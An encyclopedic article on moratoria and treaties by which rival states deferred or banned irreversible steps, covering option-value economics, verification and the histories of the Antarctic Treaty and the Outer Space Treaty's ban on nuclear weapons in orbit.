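# Moratoria and treaties on irreversible technologies agreed by ideological rivals

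## Irreversible steps and the ways to defer or forbid them

Moratoria and treaties on irreversible technologies are agreements to delay or forbid steps that cannot be undone. A moratorium halts an activity until a set date, until a condition is met, or until a later decision lifts it. A ban has no planned end, though it may include rules for amending it. Since the late 1950s, mutually hostile governments, and scientists working under them, have accepted such limits on activities in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in orbit, experiments that join DNA from different organisms, deliberate intervention in the climate, and changes to the DNA of future children.

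States that distrust each other might be expected to race towards a step that could benefit either of them, because a state that holds back while its rival goes ahead forgoes the gain and may still suffer the damage. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that this expectation comes partly from selective memory, because people remember the weapons that states built far better than the ones they dropped. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and states abandoned most of them. But in many of the cases on Maas's list, one government stopped alone because of cost, infighting or doubt that the technology would work, so these cases are weak evidence on whether two rivals can stop together.

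### What makes a step irreversible

An action is irreversible, in the most useful sense, if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take far more effort or money than the action itself. Taken literally, the word would cover every action. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and cannot get the afternoon back. Under the narrower definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a forest cleared for farmland may grow back and look much like the old one, but with a different ecology. Permanence alone also does not justify caution. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes a special principle to prevent it.

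Some steps are irreversible for physical reasons. Certain greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that regrets its emissions cannot undo them on any timescale that matters to it. Others are irreversible for biological reasons, and extinction is the clearest example. Sunstein thinks the loss of a species differs in kind from an expensive mistake, because the species was unique and no amount of money can replace it.

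The political form is harder to define because it lies in what people know and what they expect of one another. A government can dismantle every warhead it owns, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build one, as Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) observe in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*. The government's neighbours will keep planning in case it rearms.

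Restraint can also be irreversible to varying degrees, and arms negotiators have mostly used "irreversible" in this sense. In a 1993 agreement, Russia promised to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel for the United States. Mayhew and Sokov write in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility* (2025) that this step was final once American power stations had used the fuel. They treat irreversibility in disarmament as a spectrum on which the parties choose a point. Participants at a 2023 meeting at Wilton Park, a British conference centre, took a similar view and said that laws, economic ties and social change can help make reversal slow and costly.

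### The value of waiting

Economists gave the case for delay a mathematical form in 1974, in two separate papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to judge a project whose environmental costs are uncertain; their illustration was a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forest. In both analyses, a planner who replaces the uncertain future with its average, as cost-benefit analysts commonly did, leans too far towards the irreversible choice. The average leaves out option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to keep it apart from an older concept that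 depends on dislike of risk. Theirs does not.)

Waiting can have value because it lets a decision-maker refuse a step that turns out to be harmful. Suppose that taking the step now brings an immediate gain of 10, and later either a further gain of 100 or a loss of 120, at even odds. The expected total is 10 + 50 − 60, which is 0. If the decision-maker instead waits until it is clear which case holds, they forgo the 10 but take the step only in the good case. The expected total is then half of 100, or 50.

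The whole advantage comes from learning. If the wait brings no information, the decision-maker faces the same gamble as before without the opening 10, an expected loss of 10, and does best to refuse it. That leaves 0, no better than acting at the start. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general rule. Applied to this example, with B for the later result of the step and E for an average over the possible cases, it reads:

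option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, here 50, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing beforehand based on the average, here 0. The difference is never negative, because a person can always choose at least as well with the facts as without them.

Irreversibility matters as much as learning does. If the decision-maker could undo the step without loss, it should act at once, collect the 10 and reverse course in the bad case, for an expected 60. If research during the wait gives the right answer only four times in five, the expected total falls from 50 to 28, which is still better than acting without the research. A moratorium is therefore worth about as much as the research people do during it.

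Waiting is not always the better choice. If the immediate gain in the example above is more than 60, it is better to act now. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes them on the point in reply to a critic. The 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing choices, which are what most bans concern. There was a long technical dispute over whether it also holds when the choice is one of degree, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually does.

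One objection with more practical weight is that sometimes only taking the irreversible step yields the information. Fisher and Hanemann's example is offshore oil, which can't be confirmed without drilling, and they grant that this strengthens the case for doing some drilling. They think such cases are uncommon when the uncertainty is about environmental harm, because scientists can usually study the harm without causing it. The objection applies more strongly to a halt on research than to a halt on deployment, since the research may be the only way to get the answer. One response is to proceed slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model technologies such as generative AI, whose risks society learns about over time, and find that gradual adoption is best.

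The other objection is that waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter notes that warming continues while governments study the climate. But money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which carries different irreversible risks. Sunstein concludes that the likely losses on every side have to be compared, which is sensible but removes much of the simplicity that made the argument attractive.

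### When a rival can move first

The planner in the 1974 papers has no competitor. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier 2002) found that competition between firms "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so they invest almost as soon as a project breaks even. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 1999) models two firms with competing research projects. The fear that the other will get in first can push one of them to invest early, but in another equilibrium both wait longer than a single firm would.

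The earlier example can be extended to two states under three assumptions. Any state that acts early collects the 10. The later 100 goes to whichever state acts first, or is split if they act together. The loss of 120 falls on both states, whichever caused it. If both wait, they learn which case holds and take the step together only in the good one. The table shows one state's expected total.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts |
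|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 25 | −60 |
| **State acts** | 0 | −25 |

With these numbers, each side does best to wait if it believes the other is waiting, and to act if it believes the other is about to act. Self-interest is therefore enough to keep both waiting, provided each has good reason to believe the other has stopped. An agreement with some means of checking can provide that reason. If the prize were more than 200 instead of 100, each side would do better to act even if its rival waited. Reassurance alone would then not sustain the agreement, though the threat of retaliation in later rounds might. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states racing towards superintelligence, likewise finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is small. The figures here are only illustrative, but they suggest examining how much each side in the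 historical cases thought it could win and how well it could see what the other was doing.

### The instruments

The least binding way to defer an irreversible step is a voluntary pause, in which the people or governments able to take it choose to hold off. It needs no treaty and can begin immediately, but it covers only those who join, and any of them can withdraw.

A moratorium specifies more clearly what stops and for how long. It may be part of a treaty, but in arms control the word usually means a public undertaking by a single state. Simon Cleobury, a disarmament specialist writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes such undertakings as politically but not legally binding. A state can revoke one at any time, and they seldom come with inspections. Cleobury still thinks they are useful, mainly because they can prepare the ground for a treaty and because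 each year of observance makes a breach more embarrassing. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have all declared moratoria on nuclear tests, some before negotiations for a test-ban treaty began and China only towards their end, in July 1996. That treaty had still not entered into force when Cleobury wrote in November 2024, so restraint on testing still depended largely on the moratoria. Moratoria on producing material for nuclear weapons have been less successful. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared one, but this has not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a ban.

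A non-binding decision guides the conduct of the states that jointly adopt it but creates no enforceable duty. Governments that would refuse a treaty may accept such a decision, and critics can cite it when a government departs from it.

A freeze clause leaves a dispute unsettled but stops the parties from improving their positions. The model is Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. Under the official text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO 1961), no state gives up a territorial claim by joining. But nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support a claim, and the article rules out any "new claim, or enlargement of an existing claim". This removes much of the reason to hurry, because building a base can't strengthen a state's legal claim.

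A treaty ban is formally the strongest of the instruments. It creates a legal duty with no planned end, although states can usually amend the treaty or withdraw. It takes the longest to negotiate and binds only the states that join.

### Verification and the consensus rule

Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations, according to a UN panel of experts cited by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its aims are to catch cheating, deter it and give honest parties some confidence in one another. In the two-state example, verification lets a government believe that it is in the left-hand column.

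States check one another by inspecting sites, exchanging data and using "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, radars and sensors that work without entry to the other side's territory. Inspection rights in Antarctica are unusually broad, with all areas and stations open to inspection at all times (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). How much checking an agreement needs depends on what it forbids. Cleobury notes that a nuclear test is hard to hide, whereas secret preparations for one, or continued production of bomb material, may leave little for outsiders to see.

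More checking also costs more. Inspections under the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear arms were so cumbersome and expensive that the two governments agreed a leaner system for its 2010 successor. But too little checking is dangerous too. The verification system for the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles ran for only 13 years. The treaty continued without it and collapsed in 2019, and Mayhew and Sokov take this as a warning against letting verification lapse. The lapse can hardly be the whole explanation, since the United States gave Russian violations as its reason for leaving.

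Many groups of states decide by consensus, which means a text passes only if no party objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can still let it through by staying silent. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach consensus on a final document at their review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022. The consensus rule makes restraint hard to adopt, but where lifting a prohibition also requires consensus, one government can keep it in place against all the others.

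### How the cases differ

The historical cases differ too much to be treated as repeated trials of one experiment. The agreements on Antarctica and outer space were treaties negotiated by Cold War governments. Scientists themselves paused some recombinant DNA experiments, a step usually called Asilomar after the Californian conference centre where researchers met in 1975. The text on geoengineering is a non-binding decision. The moratoria on heritable genome editing are mostly calls for a moratorium, and what force they have comes from national laws. A biologist who postpones an experiment risks losing priority to a colleague, while a government that forgoes a weapon may be risking a war, so success in one setting is only modest evidence about the other.

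## The Antarctic Treaty, 1955 to 1961

The Antarctic Treaty banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and stopped its members from strengthening their territorial claims there. Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959. The steps they gave up would have been irreversible mainly for political reasons. A government that has publicly claimed territory can seldom drop the claim without humiliation, and nobody could have removed a Soviet base except by force.

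### Seven claimants and two powers that claimed nothing

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom had each claimed part of Antarctica. Most of the claims did not overlap, but those of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom did, on the Antarctic Peninsula. According to *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* (Hayton, 1960), the British claim included the whole of the Argentine sector and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one. The dispute sometimes led to confrontations on the ground, such as an Anglo-Argentine clash at Hope Bay in 1952 (Beck, *Fifty years on*). One large sector, Marie Byrd Land, was unclaimed.

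Neither superpower had claimed territory in Antarctica or recognised any other country's claim, but both reserved the right to make their own. Dobransky writes in *The Eisenhower Administration’s Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* that the American case rested on discovery, mapping and the unofficial claims of private explorers. The Soviet Union relied on history. In *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950), which went to seven governments, it demanded a part in any settlement, partly on the ground of "historical rights". *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic* explains that British, American and Soviet writers each credited a captain from their own country with the first sighting of the continent, and dated that sighting to within a year or so of 1820.

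Many officials and lawyers believed that the law required a government to keep demonstrating its sovereignty, by deeds and declarations, to keep its title. Dobransky adds that none of the seven claimants would risk taking its case to the International Court of Justice. Each expedition therefore served as evidence for a claim, and each rival expedition seemed to require a response.

### Soviet stations, and why Washington gave up on excluding Moscow

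The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a programme of coordinated research from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries joined its Antarctic part. Under a gentleman's agreement, no country was to make political gains from the work, but the agreement lapsed when the programme ended. Hayton notes that from 1 January 1959, activity in Antarctica again received "full credit" towards territorial claims.

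Australia had the most to fear from that date. Three of the four active Soviet IGY bases stood on territory that Australia claimed, according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw over the Ice* (October 1959). Shapley's *Antarctic Treaty* quotes the Australian foreign minister, Richard Casey, telling American and New Zealand ministers in September 1955 that Soviet plans for regular flights to Antarctica were "most menacing". The Australian government feared that Soviet scientists would stay on after the IGY and that Moscow would then announce a claim. In a secret cable of February 1957, it instructed its diplomats to lobby other governments against extending the IGY, since an extension would give the Soviet Union more time to establish itself (National Archives of Australia, *International scientific cooperation in Antarctica*, 1957).

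A month later Casey raised the matter with John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, who was visiting Australia, and persuaded him. Dulles (1957) wrote in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* that the existing policy of neither making claims nor recognizing them was "getting us nowhere" and was encouraging the Russians to develop what might become a base for threatening the southern hemisphere.

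The United States at first planned to make its own claim, and in June 1957 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, decided to announce the full claim after the International Geophysical Year (IGY) and a further review. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) also shows that senior officials were reluctant to spend money on Antarctica. The defense secretary complained about the cost, and President Eisenhower doubted that the country would need permanent stations there at all.

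Since 1954, American policy had been to settle the Antarctic question among friendly governments and exclude the Soviet Union. By January 1958 the State Department was reconsidering. Paul Daniels, the ambassador who ran its Antarctic diplomacy, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether the Soviet Union could "be better controlled in or out" of an international regime (*Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*, 1958). Two weeks later, Daniels argued that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever happened. He said they would redouble their efforts if the other governments excluded them, whereas a shared regime would let the Americans watch them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, objected that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviets did not. Daniels replied that this was a reason to include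 them, because they would be easier to observe inside the regime (*Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*, 1958).

On 6 March 1958, the National Security Council sided with Dulles against the Chiefs, who wanted to shut the Soviets out and claim wide areas at once. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1958), Dulles admitted to "a natural sympathy" with the Chiefs. He had begun the policy review with the same view, but he argued that the other countries would not support exclusion, that no one could push the Soviet Union out without force, and that a broad American claim would immediately set off competing claims. Burke answered that Soviet claims were very weak, since the Russian explorer Bellingshausen had only sailed around the continent and never landed. Eisenhower pointed out that Burke had not mentioned a possible Soviet base,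 which the United States could not remove without force. Burke doubted that bases in Antarctica were practicable.

### From Escudero's plan to the conference

Including Moscow left the claims unreconciled. The idea that reconciled them had come from Chile in 1948, when the United States approached the seven claimants about placing Antarctica under some form of international control. Julio Escudero, a Chilean jurist, suggested that states instead leave all the claims in place and agree not to enforce them. The plan let Chile keep its claim and gave Washington less reason to militarise the far south. American officials did not adopt it at the time but kept it as an option.

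On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries with International Geophysical Year programmes in Antarctica to a conference, as Eisenhower (1959) recalled in *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty*. Washington had considered announcing a territorial claim first, and the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* compared how Moscow might respond with and without one. The United States sent the invitation without making a claim. The Press reported in *Antarctica’s Future* (1958) that by August Casey was telling reporters the aim was "free trade" in science, no militarisation, and a freeze on all claims, including Australia's.

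The twelve governments held 60 preparatory meetings in Washington between June 1958 and October 1959. For most of that time the Soviet delegation opposed the freeze and wanted to leave claims to a separate process, perhaps a later conference. Robert Hall, writing for the Australian Antarctic Division in *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations*, credits Casey with ending the deadlock. In March 1959 Casey met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Nikolai Firubin, at a regional economic conference in Queensland. They spoke privately, mainly about reopening their countries' embassies, closed since a spy scandal in 1954, but Casey also argued for the freeze and followed up by letter. By the end of April the Soviet position had changed.

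American records suggest that Moscow also had its own reason to change. On 11 May Daniels had lunch at the Soviet embassy with the ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov. They agreed that the dispute over claims had been a misunderstanding, and Daniels thought that the Russians were "obviously impressed" by how similar the two countries' positions were, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington* (1959). After two more conversations that week, Daniels judged that the only remaining differences were over which other states could join and how to settle disputes. Casey may have persuaded the Soviets to look again at the draft, where they found a clause that protected both countries equally.

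The conference opened on 15 October and lasted six weeks. The negotiators dropped two earlier U.S. ideas, a joint administration for the continent and the option of leaving out the disputed peninsula. Dulles had expected more trouble from Chile and Argentina than from the Soviet Union. Escudero was one of Chile's three signatories.

### What the treaty says

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations text, 1961) reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. The measures it prohibits include military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. Soldiers and military equipment may still support research. The American programme depended on the US Navy, and Daniels had told Menshikov that several other countries also used military personnel.

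*Article IV* is the freeze clause. Its first paragraph has three parts, which protect different groups of states:

- Under part (a), a state that has already made a claim does not renounce it by joining. The seven claimants needed this.
- Part (b) gives the same protection to any "basis of claim", meaning grounds on which a state might claim territory in future. It covers the United States and the Soviet Union.
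- Part (c) leaves each party free to recognise or reject the claims of others. Without it, signing the treaty might have looked like consent to the existing claims.

France tried to remove part (c) on the second day of the conference. The American delegation replied that it was willing to protect claimants and expected the same protection for states that recognised no claims (Phleger, 1959, *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference*), and part (c) stayed in.

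The second paragraph of Article IV freezes territorial claims. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. The effect is clearest for the three Soviet bases in the Australian sector. Before the treaty, every winter that Soviet crews spent there might have strengthened Moscow's case, and Australia risked weakening its own by tolerating them. Article IV removed both risks, so Australia could tolerate the bases.

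The freeze also relieved claimants of the burden of proving their claims. New Zealand had done little to occupy its sector, the Ross Dependency, and doubted whether its title was valid. Gaston (1996), in *New Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961*, shows that its government wanted an agreement partly to escape this burden. But Gaston finds some evidence that the government kept worrying about the claim after the signing. That was reasonable, because all the claims would revive if the treaty ended. More than sixty years later, the dispute remains unresolved. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) still lists seven claimants, some with overlapping claims, and two powers that maintain a basis for claims of their own.

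Article V forbids nuclear explosions of any kind and the disposal of radioactive waste. According to Gaston, it caused one of the two worst arguments of the conference; the other was over who could join. Article I already ruled out weapons tests, so the question was whether to allow explosions for other purposes, such as engineering. India had already raised the danger of atomic explosions in Antarctica in a diplomatic telegram held by the Wilson Center (1956). According to Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, the United States at first opposed a ban and hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests. Moore thinks the anti-nuclear movement of the time helped to bring the ban about.

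Southern governments pressed hardest for the ban, and the Soviet Union supported them. On 3 November the delegates discussed a compromise from Australia and Argentina that would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger described the positions in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. Argentina preferred a complete ban but would settle for the compromise. New Zealand also preferred a complete ban, and Chile favoured one on all nuclear testing. The Soviet delegation wanted to remove the exception because allowing some explosions would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. The concern about inspection was reasonable, since an observer on the ice could hardly have told a weapons test from a peaceful explosion. But the delegation also said it could accept a treaty with no nuclear article, so the ban was probably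 not a Soviet condition for signing. The nuclear powers gave up less by accepting the ban than they would have a few years earlier, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then observing a moratorium on nuclear tests.

The final article has no exception for peaceful explosions. However, if all the states with a vote under the treaty join a wider agreement on nuclear explosions or waste, the article applies that agreement's rules to Antarctica too.

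Article VII lets those states send observers to any part of Antarctica at any time, without permission from the country being inspected. Observers may inspect stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and they may also observe from the air. Article VIII keeps them under the jurisdiction of their own government, so another country cannot prosecute them for what they do on duty. Governments must also announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance, so observers can compare what they find with what was declared.

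The two superpowers agreed on inspection fairly easily, although Eisenhower had predicted "a very tough inspection problem". By late April 1959 Daniels and a Soviet diplomat had agreed that the number of observers might need no limit, and in May Menshikov foresaw no major difficulty. A likely reason is that Antarctica was nobody's homeland, so American observers at a Soviet polar station would learn nothing about missile sites in Russia.

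*Articles IX and XII* cover decisions and changes to the treaty. The twelve original signatories meet regularly and recommend measures to their governments. A state that joins later may take part in the meetings only while it is doing substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. A measure takes effect when every state entitled to attend has approved it. This is stricter than a consensus rule, under which a measure passes if no state objects.

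Amendments also need the agreement of all these states. After 30 years, any of them could call a conference to review the treaty, and a majority there could propose amendments, but every state with a vote would still have to ratify each change. If they did not all ratify it within two years, any party could give notice to withdraw, which would take effect two years later. Hayton points out that the original signatories could not withdraw during the first 30 years.

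Many people mistook the review date for an expiry date, including two diplomats who had negotiated the treaty. Daniels wrote in the 1970s that it would run for 30 years, and Malcolm Booker, who had represented Australia at most of the preparatory meetings, wrote that it would expire in 1991. Beck, who collected these errors, shows that the treaty has no set duration and that its members celebrated it in 1991. The treaty is therefore a ban rather than a moratorium, although its most important clause only postpones a decision.

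The remaining disputes ended in compromise. According to the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* (1959), the United States wanted to exclude states that were not members of the UN or its agencies, as well as those with "a merely political interest" in Antarctica. The Soviet Union wanted wider membership. Under the final text any UN member may join, but only states active in Antarctic research may vote. Washington and London wanted the courts to have some compulsory role in legal disputes, but gave way when the Soviet Union and the Latin American governments refused. A case therefore goes to the International Court only if all sides consent.

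The treaty could not take effect until all twelve signatories had ratified it. Argentina, Australia and Chile were the last to do so, on 23 June 1961, and the treaty came into force that day.

### Why the rivals agreed

Antarctica had little military value in the 1950s. In 1954 American policymakers judged that it had "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance". Submarines and missiles had limited range, and the continent was very difficult to operate from, though newspapers imagined Soviet launching pads on the ice. Beck argues that each bloc cared more about denying Antarctica to the other than about using it. When rivals mainly want to deny each other a territory, a promise of mutual restraint gives both most of what they want, provided they can check that it is kept.

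Antarctica's low value made restraint easy, but governments pass up many easy agreements. They acted on this one because they feared a scramble once the IGY ended. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, called this the "fear of chaos". Beck quotes Heap's judgement that the parties gained little from the treaty and that "what they all variously stood to lose without it" made it worthwhile. The confidential records from before the treaty fit this explanation well. Australia feared a Soviet claim, Dulles expected an American claim to provoke others, and New Zealand could not afford to defend its own. The American government was also reluctant to pay for a contest over Antarctica.

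Scientific cooperation played a smaller part than the treaty's preamble implies. Henry Dater, an American official, wrote in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out", and Heap denied that the negotiators had altruism in mind. The IGY helped create the problem, since it gave the Soviet Union a reason to build stations. Its contribution to the treaty was practical, supplying the list of twelve countries and, with the end of the programme, a deadline. Its gentleman's agreement also served as a trial of the freeze clause, because for a year and a half governments worked in one another's sectors without drawing political gains from it.

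The two superpowers had each reserved rights and recognised nobody else's, so a clause that protected one also protected the other. This helps explain how quickly they settled matters in the spring of 1959. It does not explain why seven claimants agreed to let their rivals stay, which the fear of a scramble explains better. Moscow's reasons are less certain than Washington's, because American records contain only what Soviet diplomats chose to say about them.

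The timing also helped, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited the United States in September 1959 and talks on a nuclear test ban were making progress. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations soured. Beck thinks it was perhaps fortunate that the treaty was signed first.

### Did it forbid only what nobody wanted to do?

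*The Economist* welcomed the treaty in 1961 as the first truly "self denying ordinance" that all the nuclear powers had signed. A sceptic might reply that they had given up little, since nobody had a missile base in Antarctica or firm plans to build one. At the March 1958 meeting Dulles said everyone agreed that military use was unlikely in the near future, and Burke, who opposed the policy, doubted that bases would work there. On this view, the treaty formalised an existing lack of interest, and its members' compliance shows little about how rivals behave when they badly want something.

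The objection is largely right about military bases. It is weaker for nuclear explosions, which the United States had wanted to keep as an option, and weaker still for territory. In June 1957 American policy was to claim part of the continent, and the Joint Chiefs were still pressing for a large claim in 1958. The treaty ruled out any such claim while it was in force. According to Myhre's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*, Senator Clair Engle called the treaty a betrayal of American interests and a triumph for the Soviet Union, so at least one American politician thought the country was giving up something real.

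The objection also overlooks how governments valued the future. Dulles worried about what might happen in Antarctica over the next twenty years or more, and reminded the council that nobody had thought much of Alaska when the United States bought it. Donald Quarles, the acting defense secretary, saw the same uncertainty as a reason to wait, and thought the United States should conclude an agreement when it was ready to enforce it, "not years before". Waiting would have avoided a promise that might be costly to enforce. But once either side had a use for the continent serious enough to justify enforcing a ban, that side would also have had a reason to refuse the ban.

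## The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1957 to 2026

In September 1960, less than a year after the signing of the Antarctic Treaty, President Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to extend its principles to outer space. He argued that because no country had vested interests there yet, "barriers to agreement are lower than they will ever be again" (quoted in Galloway 1997, *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*). The superpowers took another six years to agree. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit but gives nobody the right to look inside a satellite. The US government accepted this knowing that it might be unable to identify a disguised bomb.

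### From Sputnik to resolution 1884

In August 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite, the United States and its Western allies proposed an inspection system for outer space as part of a package of partial disarmament, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, refused. It had little reason to open its rockets to inspectors while it was ahead. The second Sputnik, launched that November, weighed 1,120 pounds, while the satellite the United States was planning weighed 3.25 pounds.

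Eisenhower's 1960 proposal still depended on inspection. States would promise not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the United Nations would check every spacecraft before launch. Between 1960 and 1962, the Soviet Union would accept limits on the military use of space only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Western governments replied that giving up the bases would upset the military balance.

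Both countries were meanwhile exploding nuclear weapons in space. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) describes Starfish Prime, an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the summer of 1962. It damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or went up in the following weeks. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) explains that the danger continues after the blast because electrons from the radioactive debris can become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Placing a bomb in orbit is not strictly irreversible, since a government can bring down the satellite that carries it, but detonating the bomb is irreversible and damages satellites regardless of which country owns them.

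The deadlock ended in the autumn of 1963. In August the superpowers and Britain had signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and Moscow then stopped linking outer space to American bases. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement to keep objects carrying nuclear weapons out of orbit. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, said the United States did not intend to orbit such weapons. On 17 October the Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation. It calls on all states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space, and not to help others do so.

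Washington had also dropped its demand for inspections. According to *Bombs in orbit?*, a Space Review study based on American archives, the Soviets agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch and that the United States would verify compliance by its own national technical means. This condition was easier to accept because the resolution was non-binding. For the binding test ban, the United States launched its Vela satellites to detect radiation from nuclear explosions in space.

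### The two drafts of June 1966

The next round of talks began because delegates wanted rules in place before the first astronauts landed on the Moon. On 7 May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Four days later Arthur Goldberg, Stevenson's successor at the UN, gave the Soviet mission a twelve-point outline. Gromyko replied at the end of the month with four similar principles, and on 16 June both governments submitted drafts.

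The table compares their positions. It draws on the American text in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966) and on *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), by the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Celestial bodies only | Celestial bodies and all of outer space | Celestial bodies and all of outer space |
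| Weapons of mass destruction | None "on or near a celestial body" | None in Earth orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space | Soviet wording |
| Visits to stations on celestial bodies | Open "at all times" | Only by prior, reciprocal arrangement | Reciprocal, with reasonable notice |
| Reports on space activities | Compulsory | Voluntary | As far as "feasible and practicable" |
| Military installations on celestial bodies | Did not want the word "installations" | Banned | Banned |
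| Military equipment for peaceful work there | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

The United States accepted the broader Soviet scope after several pro-Western and non-aligned delegations sided with Moscow, arguing that some of the rules would be unworkable if they applied only to celestial bodies. The concession was important because the American draft would have left bombs in Earth orbit to the non-binding resolution, while the Soviet text included a binding ban on them. In return, the Soviet delegate agreed to consider American provisions on reporting and access that were missing from the Soviet draft.

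The argument over military equipment lasted until after the formal session closed. Soviet delegates said allowing it would create a loophole, while the Americans pointed out that the rockets carrying astronauts had come from military research. In the end the Soviets accepted the equipment and the Americans accepted the word "installations". The United States also lost a clause that would have let any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

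On 30 November, Goldberg reported that the negotiators still had to settle how to define outer space, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The final text does not define it. Johnson announced agreement on 8 December, governments signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it took effect on 10 October.

### What the treaty forbids

In the first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states promise not to put any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into Earth orbit, and not to install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in outer space in any other way. A state that places such a weapon in space breaks this promise even if it never detonates the weapon.

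The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use exclusively for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, installations and fortifications, all weapons tests, and military manoeuvres. As in Antarctica, soldiers may take part in peaceful research.

Article II says that no state can appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. This goes further than the freeze clause in the Antarctic Treaty, which had to leave seven existing claims in place, whereas no government had claimed any part of space. A Soviet probe carrying the country's flag had struck the Moon, and lawyers had debated the implications, but Moscow never based a claim on it. According to Dembling and Arons, the negotiators spent only a few minutes on the article.

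Article XII opens all stations, equipment and space vehicles on celestial bodies to visitors from other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable notice. This right is weaker than the Antarctic right to inspect at any time, but Washington accepted the limits because it thought any attempt to misuse them would be obvious. The article does not cover satellites, so it cannot be used to check the ban on bombs in orbit. Under Article X, a state may ask to watch the flight of another state's space objects, but the launching state only has to consider the request.

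The ban has no end date, but any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, whereas the original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty could not withdraw for thirty years. The Outer Space Treaty had 115 parties by June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

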